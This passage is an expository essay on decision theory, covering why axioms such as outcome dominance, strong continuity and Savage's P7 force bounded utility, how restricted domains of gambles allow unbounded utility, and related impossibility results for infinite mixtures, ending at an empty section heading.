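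Outcome dominance extends the expected utility formula to infinite gambles and excludes agents with unbounded utility. Both effects come from how it constrains the part of a gamble that remains after we separate out finitely many outcomes. The value of that remainder cannot cancel the value of the prizes already counted. If utility is bounded, the remainder contributes less and less as we count more outcomes, so V is an expected value. If utility is unbounded, the prizes in some gambles add up to more than any real number, so V cannot assign those gambles a value.

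The second effect extends to choices between finite gambles. Outcome dominance adds nothing when only finite gambles are considered, because every agent who satisfies the VNM axioms already satisfies it. But an agent with bounded utility must refuse some trades that an agent like Lin would accept. If u($x) = 2 − 2/2^(x/100), then $100 has a utility of 1 and every sum has a utility below 2, so the agent prefers $100 for certain to a 50% chance of any sum, however large, and a 50% chance of nothing.

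The upper limit on utility needn't be so low. If it were a million times the utility of $100, the agent would prefer a sure $100 to a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, but could prefer a slightly better chance of a large enough prize to the $100. The axioms require some limit but don't determine what it is. Someone who thinks a large enough prize can make up for any reduction in its probability therefore has a reason to doubt one of the axioms, even if they never expect to face an infinite gamble.

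### Countable Independence

Blackwell and Girshick characterized the same class of agents in 1954 without a separate dominance axiom. Their theorem, which Fishburn gives as an exercise, assumes completeness, transitivity, continuity and Countable Independence, the version of independence for infinite mixtures that Russell adopts.

This axiom replaces both independence and outcome dominance. It implies independence when applied to mixtures of two gambles, and it implies outcome dominance because a gamble is a mixture of its outcomes. The proof above then shows that utility is bounded and that V is an expected utility.

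Conversely, an agent with bounded expected utility satisfies Countable Independence, because the value of an infinite mixture is the weighted sum of the values of its parts. If no part becomes worse and one with positive probability becomes better, the sum increases.

Fishburn's *Bounded Expected Utility* (1967) starts from Blackwell and Girshick's setting. A chapter of his 1970 book, developed from the paper, examines how strong the dominance axiom needs to be. One weaker version applies only if every outcome of a gamble is strictly better than an outcome y, or if every one is strictly worse. This version is enough for countable gambles if the agent strictly prefers some outcome to another. It never applies to an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes, so it can't rule out such an agent who prefers the gamble g to every outcome.

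With continuous gambles, the weaker version can fail even when the agent has strict preferences between outcomes. Suppose an agent gives every sum below 50 cents a utility of −1 and every sum from 50 cents to $1 a utility of 1. To value a gamble, the agent multiplies each sum's utility by its probability and adds the results, ignoring any probability that is spread continuously. A spinner that stops only in the upper half of its dial has a value of 0, although every possible payout has a utility of 1.

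This agent satisfies the weaker axiom. If all the outcomes of a gamble are strictly better than y, they must be in the upper half and y in the lower half, so the gamble's value is at least 0 and y's utility is −1. The reasoning is similar if all the outcomes are strictly worse than y. But the agent violates outcome dominance, because every payout of the spinner is exactly as good as 75 cents and the spinner itself is worse.

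### Strong continuity

We can also reach bounded expected utility by strengthening continuity. Say that a sequence of gambles approaches p if the amount of probability we must move to turn each gamble into p shrinks to 0 along the sequence. Strong continuity requires that if every gamble in such a sequence is at least as good as q, then p is too, and that if every one is at most as good as q, then so is p.

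An agent with unbounded utility violates strong continuity even on the finite gambles. Suppose that u($0) = 0, u($100) = 1, and for every positive integer n there is an outcome zₙ with utility n. A gamble with a 1/n chance of zₙ and $0 otherwise is then as good as $100 for certain. As n grows, the chance of winning shrinks to 0, so these gambles approach $0 for certain. By strong continuity, $0 would have to be at least as good as $100, even though its utility is lower. Outcome dominance, by contrast, excludes this agent only when the domain includes infinite gambles.

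Strong continuity also makes V an expected utility on the countable gambles. If we keep only the first N outcomes of a gamble p and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, we get a finite gamble. As N grows, these finite gambles approach p, and their expected utilities approach that of p. If V(p) were higher than p's expected utility, some gamble r would have a value strictly between the two. From some point on, every finite gamble would be worse than r, so by strong continuity p would be at most as good as r, which contradicts V(p) > V(r). The same reasoning rules out a lower V(p).

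Strong continuity isn't enough for continuous gambles. The agent who values the spinner at $1.50 satisfies it, because moving a small amount of probability changes both the average payout and c(p) only slightly. To exclude this agent, we could also count gambles as close when their payouts are close. A gamble that is equally likely to pay 1, 2, 3, …, 100 cents is then close to the spinner, and finer divisions are closer still. This agent values all of these finite gambles at about 50 cents, so continuity would require it to value the spinner at 50 cents too.

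Economists call this version of the axiom weak continuity. According to Spinu and Wakker, it is restrictive because it forces u to be continuous. Suppose an agent can gain or lose up to $1, with u(x) = x for losses and u(x) = x + 1 for $0 or more. For this agent, any loss, however small, is worse than an even chance of $0 or losing $1, which has an expected utility of 0. But $0, the limit of ever smaller losses, has a utility of 1 and is better than the gamble. Weak continuity therefore excludes this agent, even though they maximise expected utility on all gambles over these sums. This agent does satisfy outcome dominance, as does every agent with an expected utility representation.

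Freddy Delbaen, Samuel Drapeau and Michael Kupper showed in 2011 that we don't need weak continuity when the outcomes are sums of money. They assumed an affine V on all gambles over a range of sums, and added stochastic dominance, which says that p is at least as good as q if, for every sum, p offers at least as good a chance as q of paying that much or more. These two assumptions are enough for bounded expected utility. Spinu and Wakker give a shorter proof by contradiction, using a St. Petersburg gamble. They also object to some economists' treatment of continuity as a harmless technical assumption, because it is hard to say which observable choices it excludes once the other axioms are in place.

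### Savage's seventh axiom

An agent who satisfies Savage's first six axioms ranks all acts with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, using some probability measure and utility function. The axioms also imply that any event can be divided in any proportion. If rain has a probability of 0.6, some event within it has a probability of exactly 0.3. We can find mutually exclusive events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and assign a different prize to each. Savage's framework counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act, so it includes the St. Petersburg gamble whether or not anyone offers it.

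P1 to P6 don't determine how an agent ranks such acts. Suppose the states are the points where a spinner can stop, and the agent values acts by the earlier formula, which adds the average payout to the portion of probability not concentrated on individual sums. This agent satisfies all six axioms and still prefers the spinner's payout to a certain $1.

P7 closes the gap. It compares one act, f, with each outcome that another act, g, could yield:

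- If, given some event, f is worse than every outcome that g could yield there, then f is not better than g given that event.
- If, given some event, f is better than every outcome that g could yield there, then g is not better than f given that event.

To compare acts "given" an event, we change them so that they have the same outcomes in all states outside the event. By P2, it doesn't matter which outcomes we choose. Fishburn notes that Savage's own wording is slightly stronger, but the two versions are equivalent given P1 to P6.

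Outcome dominance compares a gamble only with sure outcomes, but P7 also compares it with other acts. Savage needed the stronger comparison because he didn't require probabilities to be countably additive. For finitely many mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this to an infinite sequence of such events. Without it, an agent could expect someone to pick a whole number (0, 1, 2 and so on) while giving each number a probability of 0.

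Fishburn uses this possibility to construct an agent that outcome dominance does not exclude. The prize for number n has a utility of n/(n + 1), so the utilities are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and none reaches 1. The agent values a gamble at its expected utility plus any probability concentrated on utilities arbitrarily close to 1. For the gamble on a random whole number, the chance of picking a number below any given limit is 0, so both terms equal 1 and the agent values the gamble at 2.

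That is more than the utility of any prize, yet the agent satisfies outcome dominance. No single prize is at least as good as all the others, so outcome dominance doesn't set an upper limit on the gamble's value, but a comparison with another gamble does. An even chance of the random-number gamble or the prize for 0 has a value of 1. Every prize is worse than this mixture, so by an axiom like P7 the random-number gamble shouldn't be better than the mixture either. But the agent values the random-number gamble at 2. Spinu and Wakker report that Wakker likewise found stochastic dominance too weak without countable additivity, and replaced it with a condition modelled on P7.

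### Two gambles that differ in one prize

When Savage wrote *The Foundations of Statistics*, he believed that his seven axioms allowed unbounded utility, so he stated his theorem only for acts whose utilities lie between two fixed numbers. Some years later, while he and Fishburn were working on the theory of infinite gambles, they discovered that the axioms imply bounded utility. Every act therefore meets that restriction, and Savage had already proved the theorem for all acts without knowing it. Fishburn says that the proof of boundedness in his own book is essentially Savage's.

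The proof assumes that utility has no upper limit and derives a contradiction from two acts. To illustrate, suppose an agent has u($x) = x. Let f be the St. Petersburg ticket, which pays $2, $4, $8 and so on. Let g be the same ticket, except that it pays $3 instead of $2 if the first toss lands heads.

First, f is better than any sum of money. To compare it with $10, consider a capped ticket that pays the same as f up to $1,024, and pays $1,024 whenever f would pay more. Its average payout is $11, and it has finitely many outcomes, so the agent prefers it to $10. If f pays more than $1,024, the capped ticket pays $1,024, which is worse than every outcome f could yield in that event. By P7, the capped ticket isn't better than f given that event. In all other states the two are identical, so f is at least as good as the capped ticket and therefore better than $10. The same argument works for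 any sum, with a high enough cap, and also for g.

Second, the agent must be indifferent between f and g. Every outcome of g is a sum of money, and f is better than any sum of money, so by P7, g is not better than f. By the same reasoning, f is not better than g.

But by P2 and P3, the agent must also prefer g to f, because the two tickets pay the same except when the first toss lands heads, which has a probability of one half, and then g pays a dollar more. The agent can't be indifferent between two acts and also prefer one of them, so no such agent satisfies all seven axioms. The same argument works for outcomes other than money if we use prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and improve the first one.

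Once utility is bounded, P7 also gives the expected utility formula for all acts. Fishburn first takes an act that lies between two outcomes in the agent's ranking. Such an act is exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes. He divides the states of the original act into events within which its utilities differ very little. P7 then implies that the act's value lies between the average of the lowest utilities in these events and the average of the highest. Every other act is either at least as good as every outcome or at least as bad as every outcome, and he shows that its expected utility is the upper limit of u in the first case and the lower limit in the second.

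### Is P7 a requirement of rationality?

P7 compares f, before its result is known, with each result g could give. Under P7, if you would rather have f than any of those results, you should not prefer g to f. This seems obvious at first, but the St. Petersburg ticket makes the comparison look questionable.

Suppose one shop sells a St. Petersburg ticket for $1 and another sells one for $2, with the same coin tosses deciding both prizes. Buying the $1 ticket always leaves the buyer a dollar better off. But if the buyer's utility is u($x) = x, every possible result of buying the $1 ticket is a finite sum, and so is worse than having bought the $2 ticket and not yet seen the coin tossed. Under P7, the buyer therefore cannot prefer the $1 ticket.

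The proof doesn't settle whether to reject P7 or keep utility bounded. Someone with unbounded utility can reasonably take the example as a reason to reject P7. If utility is bounded, the problem never arises, because some possible prizes are better than the ticket, and someone with bounded utility can take the example as a reason to keep it that way.

Rejecting P7 isn't enough to allow unbounded utility if we keep even a modest form of dominance, which requires only that an act is at least as good as another if it yields at least as good an outcome in every state. The agent still prefers g to f, and P6 requires that we can divide the states into finitely many events such that g stays better than f if we change g to pay nothing throughout any one of them. But the average payout of g is infinite, so at least one of these events contributes an infinite amount to it. If g pays nothing there,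 it loses far more than its 50-cent advantage in average payout, and f becomes better. Finitely many of the lost prizes are enough to show this, so we can use P2 and the ranking of finite gambles for those prizes and the modest dominance axiom for the rest. This agent therefore violates P6, just as Lin violated the VNM continuity axiom.

Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, question whether we need P7. They argue that a theory of decisions has to cover choices between finitely many options with finitely many outcomes, and that extending it to other acts is mainly of mathematical interest. They also object to P7's assumption that every outcome can occur in every state. To use P7, we must take each outcome of g and compare f with receiving that outcome in every state. But if one outcome of g is arriving by plane at noon, it makes no sense to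 imagine receiving it in a state where the airline has cancelled the flight.

Gaifman and Liu derive utilities for finite gambles from a much weaker assumption, that there are two outcomes, one better than the other, that the agent could receive in every state. Their theory doesn't rank the St. Petersburg ticket, so utility can be unbounded. But it also doesn't apply to a bet that pays just one cent for each time a coin lands tails before it first lands heads.

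## Can utility stay unbounded if some gambles are left out?

Utility can stay unbounded if the domain leaves out every gamble whose expected utility would be infinite or undefined. The proofs from outcome dominance and from Savage's P7 both construct a gamble of the St. Petersburg type and apply an axiom to it. If the agent doesn't rank that gamble, the axiom places no condition on it and the proof cannot start. (Strong continuity is an exception, because it excludes unbounded utility even on the finite gambles.)

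An axiom like outcome dominance applies to every gamble in the domain, so it is weaker when the domain is smaller. It allows any utility function when the domain contains only finite gambles, but only bounded ones when the domain contains all countable gambles. Many domains lie between these two, and some of them include infinite gambles while still allowing unbounded utility.

### One coin, two payoff rules

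Let g be the earlier gamble that paid $1, $2, $3 and so on, depending on when a fair coin first landed heads, but with the positive whole numbers as outcomes and u(n) = n. In state n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, the first heads comes on toss n and g pays n. Utility has no upper limit here, yet the expected utility of g, the sum of n/2ⁿ over all states, is only 2. It also stays finite if the agent learns that an event with positive probability P has occurred. The new expected utility is the part of the sum that comes from states in the event, divided by P. That part is at most 2, so the result is at most 2/P. Learning that the number of tosses is even, which has probability 1/3, raises the expected utility to about 2.67, and the bound is 6. Learning that the first ten tosses all landed tails raises it to 12, and the bound is 2,048.

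If we keep the coin and the outcomes but let state n pay 2ⁿ, we get the St. Petersburg gamble, which we have to leave out because its expected utility is infinite. The states, their probabilities and the individual prizes all occur in gambles that the agent can value, so the infinity comes only from how the rule pairs prizes with states. That pairing need not look extreme. A rule that pays n² has an expected utility of 6, and one that pays 1.9ⁿ, rounded down, has an expected utility of less than 19.

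We also have to leave out every mixture that gives the excluded gamble any positive probability, since those mixtures have infinite expected utility too.

### What Fishburn's theorem requires

In 1975, Fishburn found conditions that an agent must satisfy on a restricted domain. Spinu and Wakker restate his theorem for countably additive probabilities. The theorem assumes a set of gambles that contains every sure outcome and every mixture of its members. If a gamble in the set gives positive probability to a preference interval, the set must also contain that gamble conditioned on the interval. A preference interval is a set of outcomes that includes every outcome the agent ranks between any two of its members.

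The set of all finite-average gambles over the positive whole numbers meets these requirements. A mixture of two such gambles has a finite average, and so does any gamble we get by conditioning, for the same reason as with g.

The theorem also assumes that some affine function V ranks the set as the agent does. By Herstein and Milnor's theorem, the VNM axioms guarantee this. V is then an expected utility, with a finite value for every gamble in the set, if and only if the agent satisfies two conditions:

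1. Outcome dominance.
2. Truncation. If p is better than a finite gamble q, then for some outcome x, p is still at least as good as q once we condition on receiving nothing better than x. If p is worse than q, then for some outcome y, p is still no better than q once we condition on receiving nothing worse than y.

Neither condition mentions u, and neither requires it to be bounded.

Outcome dominance excludes agents like the one who overvalued the spinner, and the truncation condition covers gambles whose prizes have no upper limit.

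To see what it adds, take a small domain that contains g. Every gamble p in it has a constant t(p) such that, from some number onward, p(n) = t(p)/2ⁿ. The constant is 0 for finite gambles and 1 for g. An agent ranks these gambles by

V(p) = average of p + t(p).

Since t of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' t values, V is affine. The agent values g at 3, although g's expected utility is 2. This satisfies outcome dominance, because g has no best prize and V is never below expected utility. It violates the truncation condition, because the agent prefers g to an even chance of 2 or 3, which is worth 2.5, but conditioning g on any upper limit gives a finite gamble with expected utility below 2.

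Outcome dominance was enough to exclude such agents on the countable gambles, because that domain contains more gambles to which we can apply it. We don't need every countable gamble to exclude them. Let Q be the gamble that picks a whole number N with probability 1/2ᴺ and then yields g conditional on more than N tosses. Q is not in the small domain, but its average is 4, so it is in the domain of all gambles with a finite average.

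If an agent values g at 3, the first N outcomes contribute less than 2, so the remainder contributes more than 1. The remainder has probability 1/2ᴺ, so on its own it is worth more than 2ᴺ. Q therefore gives the agent prizes worth more than 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Q is a St. Petersburg gamble for this agent, even though its average is only 4, and outcome dominance rules the agent out.

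Spinu and Wakker use a similar construction to show that stochastic dominance implies the truncation condition on several rich domains. The next table compares four domains of gambles over the positive whole numbers.

| Domain | Utility functions that give every gamble a finite value | Is outcome dominance enough to make V an expected utility? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite gambles | All | Yes, and V is one even without it |
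| The small domain containing g | Some unbounded ones, such as n and n², but not 2ⁿ | No |
| All gambles with a finite average | Those that grow no faster than some multiple of n | Yes |
| All countable gambles | Bounded ones only | Yes |

### Faster-growing utility leaves fewer gambles

The third row of the table is a case of a more general trade-off. Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper, whose theorem on sums of money needed no continuity axiom, also proved versions of it for restricted sets of gambles. In one version, each gamble's outcomes lie within some finite range. In another, we choose a continuous function ψ that is never below 1 and admit exactly the gambles for which ψ has a finite expected value.

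The choice of ψ limits how fast utility can grow. If u outgrew every multiple of ψ, we could find outcomes for which u is at least 2, 4, 8 and so on times as large as ψ. We could then give these outcomes probabilities so small that they contribute 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the expected value of ψ, and assign the remaining probability to some fixed outcome. The domain would have to include this gamble, but its expected utility would be infinite, because each of the chosen outcomes would contribute at least 1.

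With a constant ψ, every gamble is in the domain and utility must be bounded. With ψ(x) = 1 + |x|, utility can grow in proportion to money. An agent with u(x) = x² for gains needs a faster-growing ψ, such as 1 + x², which excludes some gambles that an agent with u(x) = x can value. One such gamble pays $2 with probability 3/4, $4 with probability 3/16, $8 with probability 3/64 and so on. It pays $3 on average, but the average square of its payout is infinite.

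Defining the domain as the set of gambles for which u has a finite expected value would be circular, because the theorem is supposed to derive u from preferences. *Unbounded expected utility and continuity* describes the difficulty as finding axioms that refer only to the preferences and the set of gambles. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, criticises a 1970 treatment by DeGroot on these grounds. DeGroot first found utilities from simpler gambles and then used them to decide which other gambles to admit. Wakker objects that the axioms for the remaining gambles can become a tautology when utilities are already available.

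Partial knowledge of u is sometimes enough to choose a safe domain before measuring any utilities. If the agent can only receive $0 or more and is averse to risk, the graph of u lies below some straight line, so every gamble with a finite average payout also has a finite expected utility. Wakker credits Ryan (1974) with this observation. It applies only to agents of this kind. The truncation condition is more general because it uses only comparisons between gambles.

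### Leaving out some of Savage's acts

Wakker extends Savage's theorem to unbounded utility in the same way. The agent ranks a set of acts that includes every act with finitely many outcomes. The set can also include acts with infinitely many outcomes, as long as it contains enough truncated versions of each.

Wakker truncates an act more mildly than Fishburn does. Fishburn removes the outcomes above a limit and spreads their probability over the remaining outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Wakker replaces the outcomes above the limit with the outcome at the limit, whereas de Finetti had replaced them with 0. If we cut off g at 3, its average becomes about 1.57 by Fishburn's method, 1.75 by Wakker's and 1.375 by de Finetti's. As we raise the limit, all three averages approach 2.

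The difference matters when probabilities are only finitely additive, as Savage allowed. Consider an agent with u(x) = x who can receive any amount above 0 and up to 1. A gamble pays 1 with probability one half and otherwise pays 1/n for a random positive whole number n, with each n having probability 0. Its expected utility is 0.5, so the agent prefers a certain 0.75. If we condition on receiving more than any given positive amount, only the prize of 1 still has positive probability, and the gamble becomes better than 0.75. This agent therefore violates Fishburn's truncation condition, even though it maximises expected utility. If we instead raise every prize below 0.4 to 0.4, the gamble is worth 0.7 and remains worse than 0.75. Fishburn also has a more complicated condition that handles such cases.

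Wakker's theorem keeps Savage's P1, P4 and P5 on the chosen set of acts, and applies P2, P3 and P6 only to acts with finitely many outcomes. A variant of P7 covers the rest. He then adds two conditions:

- Every act in the set is exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes.
- If an act f is better than an act h with finitely many outcomes, f is still better after we replace all its outcomes above some limit with the outcome at the limit. The same holds in reverse if f is worse than h and we replace its worst outcomes.

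An agent who satisfies all of these maximises expected utility, every act in the set has a finite value, and u can be unbounded. For example, the set can include acts whose utilities are normally distributed, which is impossible if u is bounded.

Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded, and other theorists had blamed P6 and P7 for this. Wakker disagrees, because both hold in his theorem. He blames the requirement that the agent rank every possible act. With unbounded utility, some acts have infinite or undefined expected utility, and he knows of no sensible way to rank all of these.

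The agents in the previous section who violated P6 or P7 ranked every act, including the St. Petersburg tickets. An agent in Wakker's theorem never has to compare two such tickets, so these axioms can hold.

We could instead keep all the acts and allow some to be incomparable. Toulet's *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) relaxes completeness for this purpose. Wakker thinks it leaves several problems open, including how to define which acts the agent can compare and what to do when utility is unbounded both above and below.

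### A discovery about utility or a fault in the axioms?

Restricted domains are central to an online dispute between Richard Kennaway and Sniffnoy. Both agree that the proof of the theorem about Savage's axioms is valid. Sniffnoy thinks the theorem is a good reason to believe that utility is bounded, but Kennaway replies in *Utility need not be bounded* that it reveals a flaw in the axioms.

Sniffnoy starts from preferences. An agent who faces any two of Savage's acts has to choose one. A utility function only describes these choices, so one that fails for some gambles is an incomplete description. On this view, insisting on unbounded utility puts the formula ahead of the preferences it was meant to describe. Sniffnoy concedes that one could consistently stop applying expected utility to infinite gambles, but finds this unacceptable because any real decision could have infinitely many possible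 results.

Kennaway compares expected utility with the area under a curve. A sine curve has an area over any finite stretch, but not over the whole line. Mathematicians define area for simple functions, extend the definition through limits as far as possible, and accept that some functions have no area, rather than concluding that the real numbers must be bounded. Kennaway revises Savage's axioms in the same way, starting with acts that have finitely many outcomes and then adding limits of such acts. He states that every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies his, with the same probabilities and utilities, and that his axioms also admit agents with unbounded utility.

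He reports that a couple of journals rejected his paper. But the claim that Savage's theorem can be repaired doesn't depend on that paper, since Wakker had already published a repair in 1993.

Their repairs treat the St. Petersburg gamble differently. Kennaway admits it with infinite utility. A version that pays an extra dollar whatever happens also has infinite utility, so his agent must be indifferent between the two. Kennaway accepts this and concludes that P2 cannot hold for such gambles. Wakker avoids the problem by leaving the gamble out of his domain.

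Both approaches exclude gambles whose expected utility is undefined. In the Pasadena game, for example, the agent wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered toss n, and loses that amount if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the terms 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Their sum approaches about 0.69 in this order but can approach any number if they are reordered, and nothing in the game makes one order the correct one.

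A commenter on Kennaway's post objected that anyone can solve a problem by excluding the hard cases. The commenter compared this to claiming to escape Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can meet a certain list of conditions, by ignoring elections in which one's own system breaks them. Kennaway answered that Savage's axioms exclude more than his do. They rule out a game whose prizes have utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on, even when it has the same probabilities as g and so an expected utility of only 2.

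The reply is correct about utility functions but doesn't fully answer the objection. An agent who satisfies Savage's axioms can rank every act made from the outcomes they recognise. The game with utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on is missing because no outcomes have such utilities for this agent, but the agent can still rank a gamble that pays these amounts in dollars. An agent with unbounded utility recognises all the outcomes of the St. Petersburg gamble or the Pasadena game, yet Wakker's theorem doesn't determine how they should choose if offered either one.

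Kennaway argues that nobody could offer the St. Petersburg game, because the organiser would need unlimited resources to cover every prize. The participant replied that the game matters if the agent gives any positive probability to being offered it. This is a serious difficulty for restricted domains. If an agent thinks every available action has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to the Pasadena game, then every action is a mixture with an excluded gamble, and the theory ranks none of them. With bounded utility, such a small chance hardly affects the decision.

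Kennaway answers that such offers lie outside the scope of the theory, and that we could equally ask what to do if mathematics turned out to be inconsistent. That may justify drawing a boundary somewhere, but it gives no guidance to an agent who already takes the possibility of such offers seriously.

Sniffnoy's claim that the agent has to choose is less decisive, because someone may pick one of two gambles without preferring it. Sniffnoy asks how an arbitrary choice would differ from indifference. If the graduate choosing between law and music had been indifferent, a small bonus would have settled the choice, and it didn't.

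The same participant preferred a different theory, due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. In it, the agent ranks events instead of acts, and the utility of an event is the agent's expected utility given that the event occurs. Kennaway pointed out that the theory requires every event to have finite utility but allows utility to be unbounded. In the coin example, if the payoff is n when the coin takes exactly n tosses, every event has finite utility, but there is no upper limit because n can be as large as we like. The agent can ask how good it would be to learn any fact about the coin, but cannot replace the payoffs with 2ⁿ, because agents in this theory can't construct new gambles at will.

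## Can added axioms leave no agent at all?

Added axioms can exclude every agent. No agent who ranks Rome, Paris and the coin toss can both satisfy independence and love suspense, and no agent who ranks the countable gambles can satisfy the VNM axioms together with outcome dominance and unbounded utility.

Theorems about the agents who satisfy such a list are still true, because a claim about every member of a class is false only if some member is a counterexample. Logicians call such a claim vacuously true when the class is empty. "Every agent who loves suspense and satisfies independence maximises expected utility" and "No agent who loves suspense and satisfies independence maximises expected utility" are both vacuously true. A valid proof of either claim doesn't show whether the class is empty. To show that it isn't, we have to describe an agent who satisfies the whole list.

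### A continuity axiom that leaves one agent

A small change to one axiom can exclude almost every agent. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025) formalises the VNM theorem for finitely many outcomes in Lean, a program that, like Isabelle, checks every step of a proof. Completeness, transitivity and independence have their usual content, but continuity covers more cases. Both the usual continuity axiom and Li's require one mixture of p and r to be better than q and another to be worse, with positive weight on both p and r. The usual axiom applies only if p ≻ q and q ≻ r, but Li's applies whenever p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r, so q can be p itself.

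Suppose an agent prefers $100 to nothing. Let p and q both be $100 for certain, and let r be nothing. Li's axiom then requires the agent to prefer some gamble between $100 and nothing, with a chance of $100 below 1, to $100 for certain. Independence requires the agent to prefer $100 for certain to every such gamble because, as in the proof of the theorem, a higher chance of the better option is always better.

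The same argument works for any two gambles that the agent doesn't consider equally good, so the only agent who satisfies all the axioms is indifferent between all gambles. This agent satisfies the continuity axiom because the axiom applies only when an agent prefers one gamble to another, and this agent never does.

The paper, dated May 2025, states the axiom in this form in both ordinary notation and Lean code. Its theorem is still true, because any constant function represents the one remaining agent, and any two constant functions differ only in their zero point. Adding Savage's P5, which requires some outcome to be better than another, would leave no agent.

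The obvious repair is to require p ≻ q and q ≻ r. Any step in the proof that relies on the stronger axiom would then need a new argument. The VNM theorem is not in doubt, since its usual proof relies on the standard axiom.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions express what their author meant or that any interesting agent satisfies them. Formal verification does help remove implicit assumptions, as Li says, but the problem here was an explicit assumption that was too strong.

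Lean can list the mathematical axioms on which a proof depends. In *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) report that the theorems they audited depend on only three standard axioms and no placeholder for a missing proof. They point out that the theorems may still have other assumptions, because a theorem's statement can contain its own. Preference axioms are part of the statement, so such an audit wouldn't detect a faulty continuity axiom.

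Li and colleagues also describe a condition of their own that was too strong. It required the difference between two fixed reference points to equal any prescribed number. They noticed the mistake when they tried the condition on a simple model, and corrected it by letting the reference points vary.

A similar test works for the continuity axiom. An agent with u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1 violates it. An attempt to prove the converse, that every expected utility ranking satisfies the axioms, would also fail. Parsert and Kaliszyk's Isabelle formalisation includes both directions, which protects it against this kind of error.

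### One gamble described in two ways

Conflicts can also arise between axioms that say exactly what their authors intended. Two impossibility results published online in 2022 use very few assumptions. The first concerns an agent's strict preferences between countable gambles, and it has three conditions:

1. Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers p to q and also q to p.
2. Endless growth: there are outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on such that the agent prefers an even chance of x₀ or x₁ to x₀, an even chance of x₀ or x₂ to x₁, an even chance of x₀ or x₃ to x₂, and so on without end.
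3. Strict mixture dominance: if we mix two series of gambles with the same probabilities, and each gamble in one series is better than its counterpart in the other, then the first mixture is better than the second.

An agent who values every extra dollar equally illustrates the conflict. Let x₀ be $0 and the other outcomes be $1, $3, $9, $27 and so on. The agent prefers an even chance of $3 or nothing, worth $1.50, to a certain $1, and prefers an even chance of $9 or nothing, worth $4.50, to a certain $3.

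Now let g pay $0 with probability 1/2, $1 with probability 1/4, $3 with probability 1/8, and so on. We can produce g directly, or draw a row of the table and then toss a fair coin to choose between the two sums in that row's last column.

| Probability of the row | Prize if we produce g directly | Prizes if we use the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $0 | $0 or $1 |
| 1/4 | $1 | $0 or $3 |
| 1/8 | $3 | $0 or $9 |
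| 1/16 | $9 | $0 or $27 |
| … | … | … |

Both methods give the same probabilities. With the coin, $1 has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, $3 has probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and $0 has probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. But in every row, the agent prefers the coin toss to the single prize. Strict mixture dominance therefore requires the agent to prefer g to g, which violates antisymmetry.

Each coin toss is better than the single prize because it includes the larger prize from the row below. In a finite table, the last row would have no row below it, so the two columns would describe different gambles.

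The proof doesn't use completeness, transitivity, continuity or a utility function, so no agent satisfies the three conditions even if we assume none of these.

### Replacing strict dominance with weak dominance

Someone could keep only weak mixture dominance for infinite mixtures, which requires that if each gamble in one series is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the mixture of the first series is at least as good as the mixture of the second. The second set of results shows that this doesn't help much. Besides endless growth, these results assume transitivity and intermediate mixtures, the condition that if q is better than p, any mixture that gives both of them positive probability is better than p and worse than q.

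For this argument, each prize need only be twice as large as the one before. Let g pay $0 with probability 1/3, $1 with probability 2/9, $2 with probability 4/27, $4 with probability 8/81, and so on, with each further prize two thirds as likely as the last. Let h be a similar gamble with a smaller chance of nothing:

| Gamble | $0 | $1 | $2 | $4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/27 | 8/81 | … |
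| h | 1/9 | 8/27 | 16/81 | 32/243 | … |

Mixing h with probability 3/4 and $0 with probability 1/4 gives g. Since h is better than $0, the intermediate mixtures axiom requires h to be better than g.

But we can also turn g into h without making it any better. First we replace the $1 prize with $0, which raises the probability of $0 to 5/9. Then we pair each remaining prize with an equal probability of $0, and replace each pair with half the prize for certain. An even chance of $2 or $0 becomes $1, an even chance of $4 or $0 becomes $2, and so on. This lowers the probability of $0 from 5/9 to 1/9. The result is h, so by weak mixture dominance and transitivity, g is at least as good as h.

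An agent could avoid this contradiction by giving up intermediate mixtures. For example, the agent could be indifferent between all gambles with infinite expected value. Such an agent doesn't care whether it receives a St. Petersburg ticket for certain or only if a coin lands heads.

### Gains and losses

If both gains and losses can grow without limit, comparing an infinite mixture with a single outcome y is enough to produce the conflict, without intermediate mixtures or a comparison between two infinite series. If every gamble in the mixture is at least as good as y, the mixture must be at least as good as y, and if every gamble is at most as good as y, the mixture must be at most as good as y. This extends outcome dominance to mixtures whose parts may themselves be gambles.

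Consider an agent who values every dollar equally, and a gamble k with these results:

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss | +$1 | −$2 | +$7 | −$14 | +$31 | −$62 | … |

We can pair each gain with the loss to its right. Within each pair, the gain is twice as likely as the loss and half as large, so every pair is worth $0. The dominance condition then implies that k is no better than $0.

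We can instead leave the $1 gain on its own and pair each loss with the gain to its right. The first pair gives a two-thirds chance of losing $2 and a one-third chance of winning $7, which is worth (−4 + 7)/3 = $1. The next pair is worth (−28 + 31)/3 = $1, and every later pair is also worth $1. By the same condition, k is at least as good as $1. By transitivity, $0 is then at least as good as $1, but the agent prefers $1 to $0.

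The first set of results includes a version of this argument that uses only strict preferences. It doesn't need transitivity, because one grouping makes the gamble better than $0 and another makes it worse than $0.

### A conflict among finite gambles

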